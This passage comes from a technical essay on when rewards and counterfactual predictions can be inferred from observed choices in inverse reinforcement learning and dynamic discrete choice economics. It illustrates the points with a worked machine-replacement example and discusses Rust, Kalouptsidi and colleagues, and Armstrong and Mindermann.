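Kang and colleagues write that researchers can choose the anchor and its reward arbitrarily, since the optimal policy remains the same. Rawat and Rust call the assumption "far from innocuous", because a wrong anchor gives wrong rewards even when the model fits perfectly. Both claims are correct, because an arbitrary anchor is harmless when the aim is to reproduce the behaviour but can be badly misleading when the aim is to learn what the person wants.

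The anchor therefore needs support from outside the data. The owner's invoices could support the first row if they show that the supplier charges the same price whatever the condition of the old machine. The second row would need evidence that worn machines run as well as good ones, which is hard to believe because people pay to replace worn machines. van der Laan and colleagues suggest that researchers could use a second dataset that includes recorded rewards.

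An option to leave is often the most defensible anchor. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Lee and colleagues (2026) of people who read fiction in instalments. A reader who abandons a story pays nothing more and gets nothing more from it, so Lee and colleagues set the reward for leaving to zero. This is still an approximation. If readers have better things to do on some evenings than on others, leaving is worth more on those evenings, and the model will wrongly attribute their leaving to a less enjoyable chapter.

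### Fewer parameters, or rewards for states only

Researchers can instead describe all the rewards with a few numbers. Rust's estimates for Harold Zurcher's buses used two, the cost of replacing an engine and the rate at which monthly maintenance costs rise with mileage. He fitted them to replacement frequencies in 90 mileage brackets, which left 88 restrictions that the data could violate. For example, the model could not have fit the data if Zurcher had replaced engines often at 150,000 miles and rarely at 250,000.

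When IRL methods describe the reward with a few numbers, these are usually weights on features such as speed or distance. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) show in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a smaller set of features makes the reward easier to identify. If no weighted combination of the features gives the same nonzero reward to every action in every state, the restriction can also fix the reward's zero point, which cannot be inferred from behaviour alone.

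This approach achieves both purposes at once, but the formula it assumes is often poorly supported. Engineers may have good reason to think that maintenance costs rise steadily with mileage, but few people have equally good reason to think that a driver's wants are a weighted sum of five things that a sensor happens to record. If the formula is wrong, the model may be rejected even though the driver optimises. With little data, the error may go undetected and the estimated weights may be wrong.

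A more drastic restriction makes the reward depend only on the state. Ng and Russell adopted it in their first treatment of IRL, and Fu and colleagues needed it to guarantee that the reward they learned for their robot ant would transfer to new conditions. Cao and colleagues derived the exact conditions under which such a reward exists. In the machine example, a state-only reward means that replacement costs nothing in itself. The only reason to replace a machine is then to have a good one next period, and that reason is equally strong whether the present machine is good or worn, so such a reward exists only if the owner replaces both at the same rate.

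He replaces 10% of good machines and 80% of worn ones, so no reward that depends only on the machine's state fits his choices. If he had replaced 60% of both, such a reward would have fitted, with a good machine worth 0.45 more per period than a worn one. That reward would have been determined up to an added constant.

The restriction fails here because it excludes the cost of replacement, and most economic decisions involve a similar cost. Rawat and Rust therefore say that economic applications rarely satisfy it. It is more plausible for a robot that has to reach a place, however it moves. When no state-only reward fits, Cao and colleagues suggest choosing the reward that depends least on actions. This method always gives an answer, so the data can no longer refute the restriction.

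### Watching the same wants in several environments

A researcher who sees how a person behaves in more than one environment can assume much less. Cao and colleagues proved that if two environments differ sufficiently in their transition probabilities or discount factors, at most one reward function fits the behaviour in both, up to an added constant.

Suppose better oil gives each good machine the owner keeps a 50% chance of staying good. He now keeps 94.4% of good machines and replaces 88.0% of worn ones. Let D₁ be the value of a good machine minus the value of a worn one before the change, and D₂ the same difference after it.

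- An owner who replaces a worn machine gets a good one next period instead of a worn one, both before and after the change. The logarithm of the odds of replacing it therefore rises by 0.9 (D₂ − D₁). The observed rise is 0.61.
- An owner who keeps a good machine used to give up 0.9 D₁ of future value and now gives up only 0.45 D₂. The logarithm of the odds of keeping it therefore rises by 0.9 D₁ − 0.45 D₂. The observed rise is 0.63.

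The solution is D₁ = 2.08 and D₂ = 2.76. Since 2.08 is ln 8, the solution implies that the reward for replacing must be the same in both states, which the first calculation assumed.

The two environments also make the model testable, because they supply four frequencies and there are only three unknowns apart from the zero point. Suppose the owner had kept 94.4% of good machines after the change but still replaced 80% of worn ones. The reward for replacing a good machine would then have to be lower than the reward for replacing a worn one by 0.68 before the change and by 1.26 after it, which is impossible if the reward function is stable.

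Cao and colleagues state their condition on the environments in a form that is hard to check. Rolland and colleagues turned it into a calculation on the transition probabilities and extended it to any number of environments, but they warn that small errors in the estimated probabilities can change the answer. Small errors also matter more when the environments barely differ. If the oil gave kept machines only a 1% chance of staying good, an error of 0.1 percentage points in how often the owner keeps good machines would shift the estimate of D₁ by more than 1. With the even chance, the same error shifts it by about 0.02.

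An approaching deadline can take the place of a second environment. Suppose the owner will close his business on a known date, after which the machine is worth nothing. In the last period he has no future to consider, so his choices reveal the immediate rewards directly. With the rewards in the first row of the table, he would replace only 38% of worn machines. His choices in the period before that show how much he values having a good machine in the last period. A theorem by Cao and colleagues implies that these two periods are enough to determine the machine's rewards, except for their zero point.

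Some ambiguity remains however many environments are observed. Rolland and colleagues proved that an observer cannot identify the full reward from behaviour if the state includes something that changes independently of the person's actions and of everything else in the state. Weather, customer demand and share prices are often modelled this way. Suppose the owner gets 5 more units of reward on every sunny day, whatever he does. He can't affect the weather, so the extra reward changes none of his choices, and no record of them can show whether he likes sunshine.

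The method also assumes that the person's wants stayed the same and that the person understood the change. If the environments belong to two people, the researcher must assume that both want the same things, so a failed test may mean only that their tastes differ. A passed test can also mislead. If the owner never learns about the better oil and goes on keeping 90% of good machines and replacing 80% of worn ones, the equations give D₁ = D₂ = 0, and one reward function, the logarithm of his choice frequencies up to a constant, fits both environments perfectly. The researcher would wrongly conclude that the owner sees no advantage in having a good machine next period.

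### Tests that a shopper can fail

Economists can test for optimisation without assuming a formula for utility or anything about noise. One basket of goods is revealed preferred to another if the shopper bought it when she could have afforded the other, and strictly so if the other would have cost less. The generalised axiom of revealed preference rules out any cycle of these preferences that contains at least one strict preference. Under Afriat's theorem (1967), a set of purchases satisfies this axiom exactly when some continuous utility function, increasing in every good, would make all of them optimal.

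The shopper with the apples and pears in the previous section violates the axiom. She paid 7 for each basket when the other would have cost 5, so her choices imply that she strictly prefers each basket to the other.

With three goods, a violation can be harder to see. Someone with 2 to spend buys an apple when apples cost 2, pears 1 and plums 3. She buys a pear when pears cost 2, plums 1 and apples 3, and a plum when plums cost 2, apples 1 and pears 3. No two of these purchases conflict, but together they rank the apple above the pear, the pear above the plum and the plum above the apple.

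The test has content because it combines two restrictions of the kind discussed above. The utility function must increase with every good, and the same function must explain purchases under several sets of prices. With only one purchase, a shopper who spends all her money would always pass.

*Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) applied the test to data from an experiment by Ahn and colleagues (2014). In each of 50 rounds, 154 subjects divided a budget among three accounts, each of which paid out in only one of three possible states. Prices varied at random. Subjects knew that one state had a probability of one third, but not how the remaining two thirds were split between the other two. Only 20 subjects (13%) satisfied the axiom exactly. None passed a stricter test that required them to maximise expected utility while treating the three states as equally likely.

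Afriat also proposed an efficiency index to measure how close choices come to being consistent. It is the largest share of each budget at which all the contradictions disappear. For the shopper with the apples and pears it is 5/7, or 0.71, so her inconsistency may have wasted up to 29% of her money. In the experiment, 68% of subjects scored above 0.9 even when Dembo and colleagues also required them to treat the two uncertain states alike and to respect the known probabilities. Most of these subjects therefore did not exactly maximise a stable utility function, but for many of them the assumption is a fair approximation.

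The same choices can look much less rational under stronger assumptions. One subject bought nearly equal amounts of the two accounts with unknown probabilities, apparently to avoid depending on either. The subject's index was 0.94 for maximizing some increasing utility function but only 0.66 for maximizing expected utility. A researcher who tested only expected utility might have blamed poor reasoning for choices that mostly reflected a dislike of unknown odds.

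### Could the test have failed anyone?

Passing a test of optimisation is weak evidence that a shopper optimises if one who doesn't would probably pass it too. In 1962 Gary Becker considered consumers who choose at random among the baskets that use up their budget. On average they still buy less of a good when its price rises, because the higher price puts large amounts out of reach, so a falling demand curve is weak evidence that anyone optimises. For example, if such consumers have 7 to spend on apples and pears, and every division of the money is equally likely, they buy 3.5 apples on average when an apple costs 1 and 1.75 when it costs 2.

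In 1987, Stephen Bronars used Becker's consumers to measure the power of revealed-preference tests, which is the chance that random choices fail them. If the shopper picks a random point on each of her two budgets, each basket has a one-in-three chance of being affordable at the other's prices. She fails the test only if both baskets are, which happens one time in nine, so she passes 89% of the time. If she makes ten random purchases at each set of prices, she passes about 3% of the time.

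Observing more purchases does not make the test stricter if income changes too much. Suppose the shopper has 7 to spend at the first prices and 20 at the second. She could afford any of her earlier baskets at the second prices and budget, but none of her later baskets at the first, so no pair of choices can conflict. Records from a period of fast-growing incomes may therefore satisfy the axiom whatever people choose. Dembo and colleagues attribute the low pass rate in their data to the power of the experiment, whose 50 random budgets often cross.

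### Do the auxiliary assumptions do all the work?

Conlisk cites Herbert Simon, Kenneth Arrow and Arthur Goldberger for the more general objection that optimisation by itself yields few predictions, and that most predictions come from the auxiliary assumptions economists add to it. The machine example partly supports this objection, because every refutation so far needed a restriction on rewards or a requirement that they stay the same.

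However, the restrictions alone would not have refuted anything. The assumption that replacing earns the same in both states is compatible with any choice frequencies until someone specifies how the owner turns rewards into choices. To see what optimisation contributes, suppose that the owner ignores the future, but that keeping a worn machine still earns 0 and replacing still earns the same in both states. His behaviour then implies that keeping a good machine earns 3.58, as before, but that replacing earns 1.39 instead of −0.49.

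The two accounts of the owner imply different values for a cost ratio that his books might show. If he looks ahead optimally, a replacement costs him 1.14 times the extra expense of running a worn machine for one period. If he ignores the future, it costs him 0.61 times that expense. With the auxiliary assumptions unchanged, a ratio of 0.61 in the books would count against optimal foresight.

It would count against foresight only to the extent that the books record everything he cares about. They may omit the nuisance of a breakdown or the day he loses when a new machine arrives. The assumed discount factor could also be wrong. A ratio of 0.9 fits neither account, but it does fit an owner who plans optimally with a discount factor of about 0.49.

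## Predictions that do not need the true reward

Restrictions on rewards can single out one reward function, but researchers often have little evidence for these restrictions. Without knowing the true reward, they can still predict what a person will do in a new situation if every reward function that fits the person's past behaviour gives the same prediction. Economists then say that the counterfactual is identified, even though the reward is not. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, worked out which counterfactuals have this property in models of repeated choice like Rust's.

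### Adding a known amount

Suppose a scheme pays the machine's owner 0.5 for each replacement, whatever state the machine is in. Two very different rewards fit his past choices: the logarithm of his choice frequencies, and the costs derived by assuming that replacing the machine gives the same reward in both states.

Both rewards nevertheless predict the same response. Let ΔV(s) be the amount by which the scheme raises the value of being in state s, and let g(s, a) be the payment for action a. At a noise scale of 1, the soft Bellman equations before and after the scheme imply that

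ΔV(s) = log Σ π(a | s) exp(g(s, a) + β E[ΔV(s′)])

where the sum runs over the actions and π is the policy from before the scheme. The reward has dropped out. What remains is the old choice frequencies, the payment, the discount factor and the transition probabilities, all of which the researcher knows or has assumed.

For the machine, the solution is a gain of 2.30 if the owner starts with a good machine and 2.51 if he starts with a worn one, because he is likely to collect the payment sooner with a worn machine. This narrows the gap in value between good and worn machines by 0.22, which slightly weakens his reason to replace. The log odds of replacing therefore rise by 0.5 − 0.9 × 0.22, or about 0.31, so the odds rise by a factor of 1.36 in both states. He now replaces 84% of worn machines instead of 80%, and 13% of good ones instead of 10%.

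This makes it possible to test the hypothesis of optimal choice without restricting the form of the reward. If the owner responded by replacing 95% of worn machines, no stable reward function would let the model explain his behaviour both before and after the scheme. However, the prediction depends on the discount factor. An owner who ignores the future would replace 87% of worn machines and 15% of good ones, although the logarithmic reward fits his original behaviour equally well at any discount factor.

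### Changing what an action leads to

Now suppose there is no payment, but new machines have become unreliable. The owner knows that a replacement gives him a good machine next period only half the time, and a worn one otherwise. The table shows the predictions from three rewards that all fit his earlier choices perfectly.

| Reward | Worn machines replaced | Good machines replaced | Change in value, starting with a worn machine |
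|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change (all three) | 80% | 10% | |
| Logarithm of frequency | 80% | 10% | 0 |
| Replacing pays the same in both states | 66% | 5% | −5.29 |
| Keeping pays the same in both states | 87% | 16% | +4.29 |

The logarithmic reward predicts no change because it makes every state worth zero, so the owner doesn't care which state he ends up in. It would predict no change for any other transition probabilities too, so for this kind of counterfactual it is no better than copying the table of frequencies.

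If the reward for replacing is the same in both states, the owner replaces machines to have good ones. A good machine is now worth 2.56 more than a worn one, up from 2.08, because it is harder to obtain. But a replacement delivers a good machine only half the time, so its discounted benefit falls from 1.87 to 1.15. The owner in the last row enjoys replacing worn machines, so he prefers a replacement to fail because he can then do it again.

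Potential-based shaping explains the disagreement, because its additions cancel over time only if they are calculated with the transition probabilities the owner faces. The logarithmic reward for replacing a worn machine is −0.22. In terms of the owner's costs, this number includes the future value of a good machine that he was certain to get. Once he has only an even chance of getting it, the same calculation would give −1.16, but a researcher who treats the logarithmic reward as what the owner wants would still use −0.22. A payment doesn't cause this problem because it doesn't change the transition probabilities.

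Watching the owner after the change would test the model, because every reward function implies that the odds of replacing change by the same factor in both states. Under the second reward in the table, for example, they fall by about half. If he replaced 66% of worn machines but still replaced 10% of good ones, no stable reward would fit. If the odds did change by the same factor in both states, the size of that factor would show which of the rewards was right. This assumes that he had noticed the change, since an owner who hadn't would behave just like one with the logarithmic reward.

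### Which predictions the rewards share

Observed behaviour determines the reward except for one free number per state, so a counterfactual is identified exactly when the predicted choices do not depend on those numbers. Kalouptsidi and colleagues expressed this as a condition on the transition probabilities and the proposed change, which a researcher can often check before estimating any reward.

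| Change | Example | Do the rewards that fit agree on behaviour? |
|---|---|---|
| Add a known amount to a reward | Pay 0.5 per replacement | Yes |
| Remove an option | Forbid the replacement of good machines | Yes, if the remaining actions lead where they did before |
| Add an option | Offer repairs | Only if its reward and consequences are suitable combinations of those of existing options |
| Change different rewards by different percentages | Halve the cost of replacement | No |
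| Change the transition probabilities | Make replacement unreliable | Only under restrictive conditions |

For example, if the owner could no longer replace good machines, every reward that fits predicts that he would replace 79% of worn ones. He would replace slightly fewer than before because a good machine is worth a little less to him if he has to keep it.

To calculate a subsidy of half the cost, as in the fourth row, researchers must know the full cost, which they don't need for a fixed subsidy of 0.5. In the earlier subsidy example, a good machine cost nothing to run and replacing a machine cost 4.07, so the government paid 2.03 and the owner kept 72% of good machines. Adding 3.58 to every reward changes none of his original choices but reduces the apparent cost of replacement to 0.49. Half of that is 0.24, and the model then predicts that he keeps 89% of good machines.

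The prediction can even be that a subsidy reduces replacement. If the reward for keeping a machine is zero in both states, the reward for replacing a worn one is 2.74. "Halving the cost" then halves a positive reward, and the owner replaces only 66% of worn machines. Specifying the subsidy as an amount, for example from an invoice, solves this because all the rewards give the same prediction for a payment of a known size.

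Kalouptsidi and colleagues show the same problem with a simulated firm that decides each period whether to be in a market. Entering costs 9, staying has a fixed cost of 5.5, and the firm recovers 10 when it leaves. Researchers rarely have data on such costs and usually assume that one of them is zero. They would infer an entry cost of −0.5 if they assumed that the firm recovers nothing on leaving, and 113.5 if they assumed no fixed cost, even though both models fit the firm's behaviour perfectly.

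At a medium level of demand, a firm outside the market enters 87.5% of the time. A subsidy of 0.9 raises this to 90.3%, and both wrong models predict this exactly. A subsidy of 10% of the entry cost is also worth 0.9 and has the same true effect, but one model predicts that entry falls to 87.3% and the other predicts that it rises to 99.8%. The entry cost in the first model is negative, so a subsidy of 10% of that cost acts as a tax.

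The problem also affects Rust's demand curve for bus engines. Suppose the cost of replacing an engine can vary with its mileage, and higher wages raise this cost by some percentage. Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that the rewards that fit Zurcher's choices then imply different numbers of engine replacements. Rust obtained a definite answer by assuming that replacement cost the same at every mileage and that a new engine cost nothing to operate.

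### Where partial knowledge of the reward is enough

If researchers know part of the reward, they can predict behavior under some changes to transition probabilities without knowing the rest. For example, a firm's profits may depend on demand, which it cannot influence, and on entry and exit costs that researchers don't observe. If researchers can calculate the profit at each level of demand from prices and quantities, they can predict how the firm would respond to more volatile demand. They don't need to know the entry and exit costs because more volatile demand does not change how the firm's own actions lead to them.

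Kalouptsidi and colleagues applied this reasoning to American farmland, where owners decide each year whether to plant crops. A standard method assumed that leaving land unplanted involved no switching costs or benefits, however long it had been unplanted. They compared it with a method that used the land's resale price to measure its value to the owner. The second method did not need the assumption, so they could test it, and they rejected it based on the data.

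This made no difference to the predicted long-run elasticity, which was 0.57 under both methods, meaning that if crops paid 10% more, the area under crops would eventually grow by about 5.7%. Variation in crop returns had already shown how strongly owners respond to money, with one unit of reward worth about 734 dollars per acre (the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 358 to 1,110 dollars). Without such a conversion, we would not know how much a subsidy in dollars adds to the reward.

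The two methods disagreed about the effect of a change that resembled a tax on fertiliser. Leaving a field fallow for a year lets the soil recover, so the researchers raised the cost of replanting by a tenth of the estimated benefit of a fallow year. They predicted less cropland when they used resale prices, but more with the standard method. The standard method had estimated that a fallow year made planting more expensive, so the tax became a subsidy in its predictions. Its fit to the owners' past choices did not reveal this problem.

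### Agreement on behaviour but not on welfare

Policymakers often want to know whether people would be better off, which requires more than predicting behaviour. All the rewards that fit imply the same gain to the machine's owner from a payment of 0.5 per replacement, but Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that rewards that imply the same behaviour can still imply different welfare.

Suppose that every reward doubles. Every reward function that fits the data then predicts that the owner will replace 95% of worn machines and 1% of good ones, since larger stakes make his choices less random. If a good machine costs nothing to run and everything else is a cost, the doubling leaves him 22.7 worse off, starting with a worn machine. If each reward is 3.58 higher before the doubling, he is 13.1 better off. The doubling mostly increases his costs in the first case and his benefits in the second, but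 he makes the same choices in both because he receives the added amount whatever he does.

van der Laan and colleagues prove a useful result for a narrower question. Consider any two policies in the environment where researchers observed the person, with the same discount factor. The difference between their values is the same under every reward that fits. A researcher can therefore use the logarithm of the observed frequencies to compare the two policies, even though it isn't what the person wants. This works for the machine. A fixed rule of always keeping good machines and always replacing worn ones earns 2.56 more than the owner's present policy, starting with a worn machine, under both the logarithmic reward and the costs. (The figure leaves out any hidden payoffs that explain his apparent randomness.)

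### Ranges and confidence intervals

When the possible rewards give different predictions, a researcher can still report the range of those predictions. In *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues developed methods to calculate such ranges and to narrow them with mild assumptions. Suppose the supplier of the unreliable machines gives a trade-in allowance between 0 and 1 higher for a good machine than for a worn one, and replacement otherwise costs the same for both. The owner would then replace between 58% and 66% of worn machines. This range is less precise than a single number, but it needs a weaker assumption and still rules out the prediction that his behaviour stays the same.

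The calculations so far used exact choice frequencies, which researchers don't have in practice. With many states, they have to estimate choice probabilities with flexible machine-learning methods. These methods usually smooth the data, which introduces errors that may not average out. Van der Laan and colleagues start with the prediction implied by the estimated probabilities, then correct it based on how far those probabilities differ from the recorded choices.

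For example, suppose smoothing leads a researcher to estimate that the owner replaces 12% of good machines when the true figure is 10%. The estimated log odds of replacement are then −1.99 instead of −2.20. The correction multiplies the observed frequency minus the estimated probability, −0.02, by the sensitivity of the log odds to the probability, 1/(0.12 × 0.88) = 9.47. Adding the result, −0.19, to the estimated log odds gives −2.18. Apart from sampling error in the observed frequency, the error falls from 0.20 to less than 0.02.

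A similar correction applies to predictions that depend on whole sequences of choices and on estimated transition probabilities. Van der Laan and colleagues show that, if the initial estimates are accurate enough, the corrected estimates have valid confidence intervals and are as precise as the data allow in large samples. They also apply the method to cases where options are removed, such as a restricted menu of medical treatments.

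These intervals account for sampling error but not for the ambiguity of the reward. With enough data, the interval around the logarithmic reward's prediction for unreliable machines could be very narrow, and the prediction would still be wrong if the owner cares about costs. Van der Laan and colleagues warn that comparisons under new transition probabilities or a new discount factor generally need further assumptions.

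### Tests on new behaviour

Whether people respond as a model predicts is an empirical question. Galiani and Pantano regard randomised trials as the best opportunity to test structural models outside the data used to estimate them. They advise researchers who have good experimental variation to keep some of it for testing instead of using it all for estimation.

The successful predictions that Rawat and Rust cite include one by Todd and Wolpin (2006) about a school subsidy experiment in Mexico. Todd and Wolpin used the control group to estimate a model of how parents decide about schooling and having children. A school subsidy adds to the reward for sending a child to school, so all the rewards that fit the control group should lead to largely the same prediction of its effect, provided that researchers know how much the money matters to families. The success therefore supports the model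 of choice more than it supports any assumption used to select one reward.

The other prediction that Rawat and Rust cite comes from *Consumer Engagement with Sequential Content*, in which Lee, Sudhir and Wang modelled readers of serial fiction using 15 months of reading and payment records. They found two main groups, one that pays to read on and one that waits for free access. They then simulated other policies and found that free instalments could increase a reader's later purchases, and that changing the waiting time could move readers towards paying.

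These last results are simulations, not observed outcomes. They also differ in how much they depend on the assumption that leaving a story earns zero. A price cut adds a known amount to the reward for reading on, whereas a longer wait changes what happens to a reader who doesn't pay, much as unreliable machines change what happens to an owner who replaces. Data on waiting times would therefore be a more demanding test. *Pay Now or Wait to Unlock?*, a separate study of an American fiction platform, has such data from a natural experiment with shorter waits, covering 10,000 series and over a million users. Shorter waits increased reading substantially. Moderate cuts to the wait could raise revenue, but drastic ones could reduce paid reading.

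*Binge Consumption of Online Content* (2017) modelled how learners on Coursera, an online-course provider, choose between lectures, quizzes and breaks. It compared a version of the model in which learners ignore the future with one in which they look ahead in a boundedly rational way. It then checked the model's predictions against data from after Coursera gave learners new options by releasing material all at once instead of in sequence. Comparing models in this way can be more informative about rationality than the success of a single model, because it tests the assumption of foresight against an alternative.

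In machine learning, the simulated ant of Fu and colleagues (2018) tests transfer to new transition probabilities, since disabling two legs changes where each movement leads. The imitation policy failed, as one would expect of a method that repeats old choices. The inferred reward succeeded, but this depended on selecting a suitable one. The logarithmic reward would not have led an ant to change its movements. The experiment provides no evidence about human rationality, because the demonstrator was a program that had learned to maximise a known reward.

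The Google Maps study by Barnes and colleagues (2024) used human choices. Rawat and Rust report that its method improved route quality, which is good evidence that the inferred reward is useful for recommending routes. It is weaker evidence that the reward captures what travellers want, because a method that only summarised their habits might also recommend good routes on familiar roads. Testing the method during road closures would better distinguish these two possibilities, because closures change which routes are possible.

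### What accurate predictions show about rationality

Galiani and Pantano identify two key assumptions in traditional structural models: that the researcher has correctly specified what the person is trying to achieve, and that the person finds the best way to achieve it. A prediction depends on both assumptions together, and an error in one can cancel an error in the other.

Suppose the machine's owner has an irrational attachment to his machines, which makes keeping one seem better by 3 than it is, now and in every future period. He behaves exactly like a rational owner whose reward for keeping is 3 higher. A researcher who assumes rationality will infer the wrong reward but still correctly predict that a payment of 0.5 raises his replacement of worn machines to 84%. But the researcher will misestimate the owner's welfare. The payment benefits him more than the model implies, because it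 partly corrects his habit of keeping machines too long.

Accurate predictions count against some accounts of how people choose. An owner who follows a fixed habit would not respond to the payment, and one who ignores the future would respond more strongly than the model predicts. But many ways of thinking lead to the predicted response, including rules of thumb that people adjust when prices change. An accurate prediction supports using the model for similar predictions, though it doesn't show that people solve Bellman's equation.

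*Understanding electricity consumption behaviour through Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) infers rewards from households' use of electricity, but it describes them as a compact representation of behaviour and not as "a direct psychological measure of household preferences". Such a representation is enough to forecast demand. A company that wants to give its users what they value needs rewards that do measure preferences. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) presents a model in which people with inconsistent preferences spend long sessions on a media platform and get very little value from them. In this model, a change to the platform can steadily increase use until people suddenly quit. A platform that infers value from session length could predict the next session well and still make its users worse off.

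Even when every reward that fits leads to the same answer, the welfare conclusion can depend on how the researcher interprets randomness in choices. Always keeping good machines and replacing worn ones would earn the owner 2.56 more than his present policy if only the inferred rewards count. But if he departs from this rule because of things the researcher can't see, such as a strange engine noise, their effect on his payoff counts too, and following the rule would leave him 1.67 worse off.

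## When planning ability is unknown too

People fall short of optimal planning in ways that nobody fully understands, but a researcher still has to assume something about how they choose. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that without such an assumption, no amount of observed behaviour is enough to infer both what people want and how well they plan.

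### Behaviour as a planner applied to a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns a reward function into a policy, so it contains all of the person's foresight, mistakes and habits. A planner and a reward are compatible with an observed policy π if p(R) = π. They set aside any shortage of data by assuming that the researcher knows the whole policy and can predict every action. They consider only policies that always take the same action in a given state, such as keeping every good machine and replacing every worn one.

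They prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward into that policy. The proof is to choose a planner that returns that policy whatever the reward is. For example, the machine's owner might want worn machines. If his planner returns "keep good ones, replace worn ones" regardless of what he wants, he will still behave exactly as the researcher observes.

With the softmax planner fixed, many rewards fitted the owner's behaviour but most did not. If the planner is unrestricted, every reward fits, so his behaviour rules out nothing about what he wants. Watching him in a second environment no longer helps. It narrowed down the rewards earlier because one planner had to explain his choices in both environments, but an unrestricted planner can be defined as a list of what he does in each.

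Assigning probabilities does not avoid the problem. Suppose a researcher is considering ten reward functions. The owner has four possible policies, because he can keep or replace in each of two states. A planner assigns one of these policies to each reward function, so there are about a million (4¹⁰) possible planners. Whichever reward is true, exactly a quarter of the planners lead to the observed policy. If the researcher considers all planners equally likely, the observation is equally probable under all ten rewards and gives no reason to prefer any of them. A researcher who considers some planners more likely than others can learn about the reward, but what he learns depends on those probabilities, which do not come from the observed behaviour.

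This ignorance matters to anyone who wants to act on the owner's behalf. A policy's regret is the maximum obtainable reward minus the reward the policy obtains. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues (2017) to show that any policy a helper follows has, under some reward function, at least half of the largest possible regret.

The machine example shows why. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.9. Total discounted rewards then lie between −10 and 10, and the largest possible regret is 20. Under one reward function, keeping a machine always earns 1 and replacing it always earns −1. A helper whose policy earns a total of x has a regret of 10 − x. If the owner's true rewards are the reverse, the same policy earns −x and has a regret of 10 + x. The two regrets add up to 20, so at least one of them is 10 or more.

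This bound describes the worst case, and a helper with good reason to think one reward more likely than its opposite can expect to do better. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose choosing whatever performs best under the worst reward still compatible with the evidence. That is a sensible precaution once the evidence has excluded most rewards, but if it has excluded none, even the most cautious choice is subject to the bound.

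### A cost, nothing or a pleasure

Much less extreme uncertainty about the planner can change what a researcher concludes. Return to the owner who keeps 90% of good machines and replaces 80% of worn ones. Suppose again that keeping a worn machine earns 0 and that replacing earns the same in both states. At a noise scale of 1, the reward for replacing is then

c = ln 4 − β ln 8

where β is the discount factor. The sign of c depends on how far the owner looks ahead.

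| Assumed planner | Reward for keeping a good machine | Reward for replacing |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax, β = 0.9 | 3.58 | −0.49 |
| Softmax, β = 2/3 | 3.58 | 0 |
| Softmax, no foresight (β = 0) | 3.58 | 1.39 |
| Reversed softmax, β = 0.9 | −3.58 | 0.49 |
| Ignores the reward | Anything | Anything |

All five rows fit the data perfectly. Under the softmax rule, the more weight the owner gives to having a good machine next period, the less he has to like the act of replacing the machine to explain his choices. If β is 0.9, he dislikes the task and would be better off if someone did it for him, but if he has no foresight, he enjoys it and would be worse off.

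A discount factor of zero could describe an owner who doesn't care about next month, which is a fact about his preferences, or one who cares but doesn't think ahead, which is a flaw in his planning.

The reversed planner in the fourth row takes better actions less often. Under this planner, the owner hates good machines but keeps choosing them. Few people would take this explanation seriously, but the choice frequencies do not rule it out.

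### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

Scientists routinely face many theories that fit the same data, and they often choose the simplest. Perhaps the absurd planners are also needlessly complicated, so that Occam's razor would remove them. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it does not, using three "degenerate" pairs of planners and rewards:

- An indifferent planner with a reward of zero everywhere. The owner wants nothing and follows his rule regardless.
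- A greedy planner, which picks the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the owner does and 0 for anything else. He wants only to do what he does.
- An anti-greedy planner, which picks the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever he does and 0 for anything else. He dislikes everything he does and always does it.

The first two describe a person who never makes a mistake, and the third a person who makes nothing else.

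To measure simplicity, they use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of an object. Their argument has three steps:

1. Any compatible pair yields the policy, since one only has to apply the planner to the reward. A program that produces the pair therefore needs just a few more lines to produce the policy.
2. From the policy, a few more lines produce any of the degenerate pairs.
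3. So each degenerate pair is at most slightly more complex than the simplest compatible pair, whatever that is.

If the simplest pair took a million bits and the extra lines took a thousand, no degenerate pair would need more than 1,001,000. But the true pair might still be the simplest, and even a small margin could then make it far more probable than the degenerate pairs, because a standard simplicity prior halves the probability of a hypothesis for every additional bit. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore also need their conjecture that any pair that agrees with human judgements about rationality is substantially more complex than the simplest one.

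They give several reasons for the conjecture. One is that a reasonable pair has to specify the size of every bias. In anchoring experiments, for instance, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to state how much of each price was a mistake. Another reason is that philosophers and scientists have looked for a simple account of human rationality for thousands of years without finding one.

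These reasons show that the true pair is complex, but the conjecture requires it to be more complex than the shortest program for the behaviour, and human behaviour is also very complex. If people's actions result from something like wants and planning, the shortest program might work by calculating those wants and plans. The argument from degenerate pairs would also apply to physics. The theory "The universe began empty, and a law lists everything that happens" is barely longer than the shortest description of all events, yet few physicists conclude that simplicity is no guide to the laws of nature.

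A better reason for the conjecture is that a planner and a reward contain information about how far each action falls short of the best one, which the policy lacks. Specifying this information takes extra bits unless some simple rule can extract it from behaviour. Nobody has found such a rule or shown that none exists, so this half of the argument remains unproven.

The argument from the reversed pair is stronger because it does not need the conjecture. For any planner and reward, one can reverse the sign of the reward and have the planner reverse it back. The behaviour is identical, and the program is longer by only two minus signs. Even that small difference depends on the programming language. Economists usually describe people as maximising rewards, while control engineers describe machines as minimising costs. A language with a built-in instruction for one would make programs that do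 the other slightly longer. The choice of language seems a poor basis for inferring whether the owner likes good machines.

### Other measures of simplicity

Kolmogorov complexity is open to criticism as a measure of what scientists mean by simplicity. No program can calculate it for every object, and its value depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that someone could design a language in which the true planner and reward have the shortest code. They reply that a reasonable language would express basic operations such as "take the maximum" and "apply this function" briefly, but no one has settled what makes a language reasonable.

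They also consider counting running time as well as length, since the degenerate pairs might be short but slow. The indifferent planner runs as fast as the policy does, so running time gives no reason to reject it. The greedy planner seems slower, because it has to compute what the owner would do separately for each action it compares. But they show that a small shortcut removes the difference if the planner can read the reward function's code.

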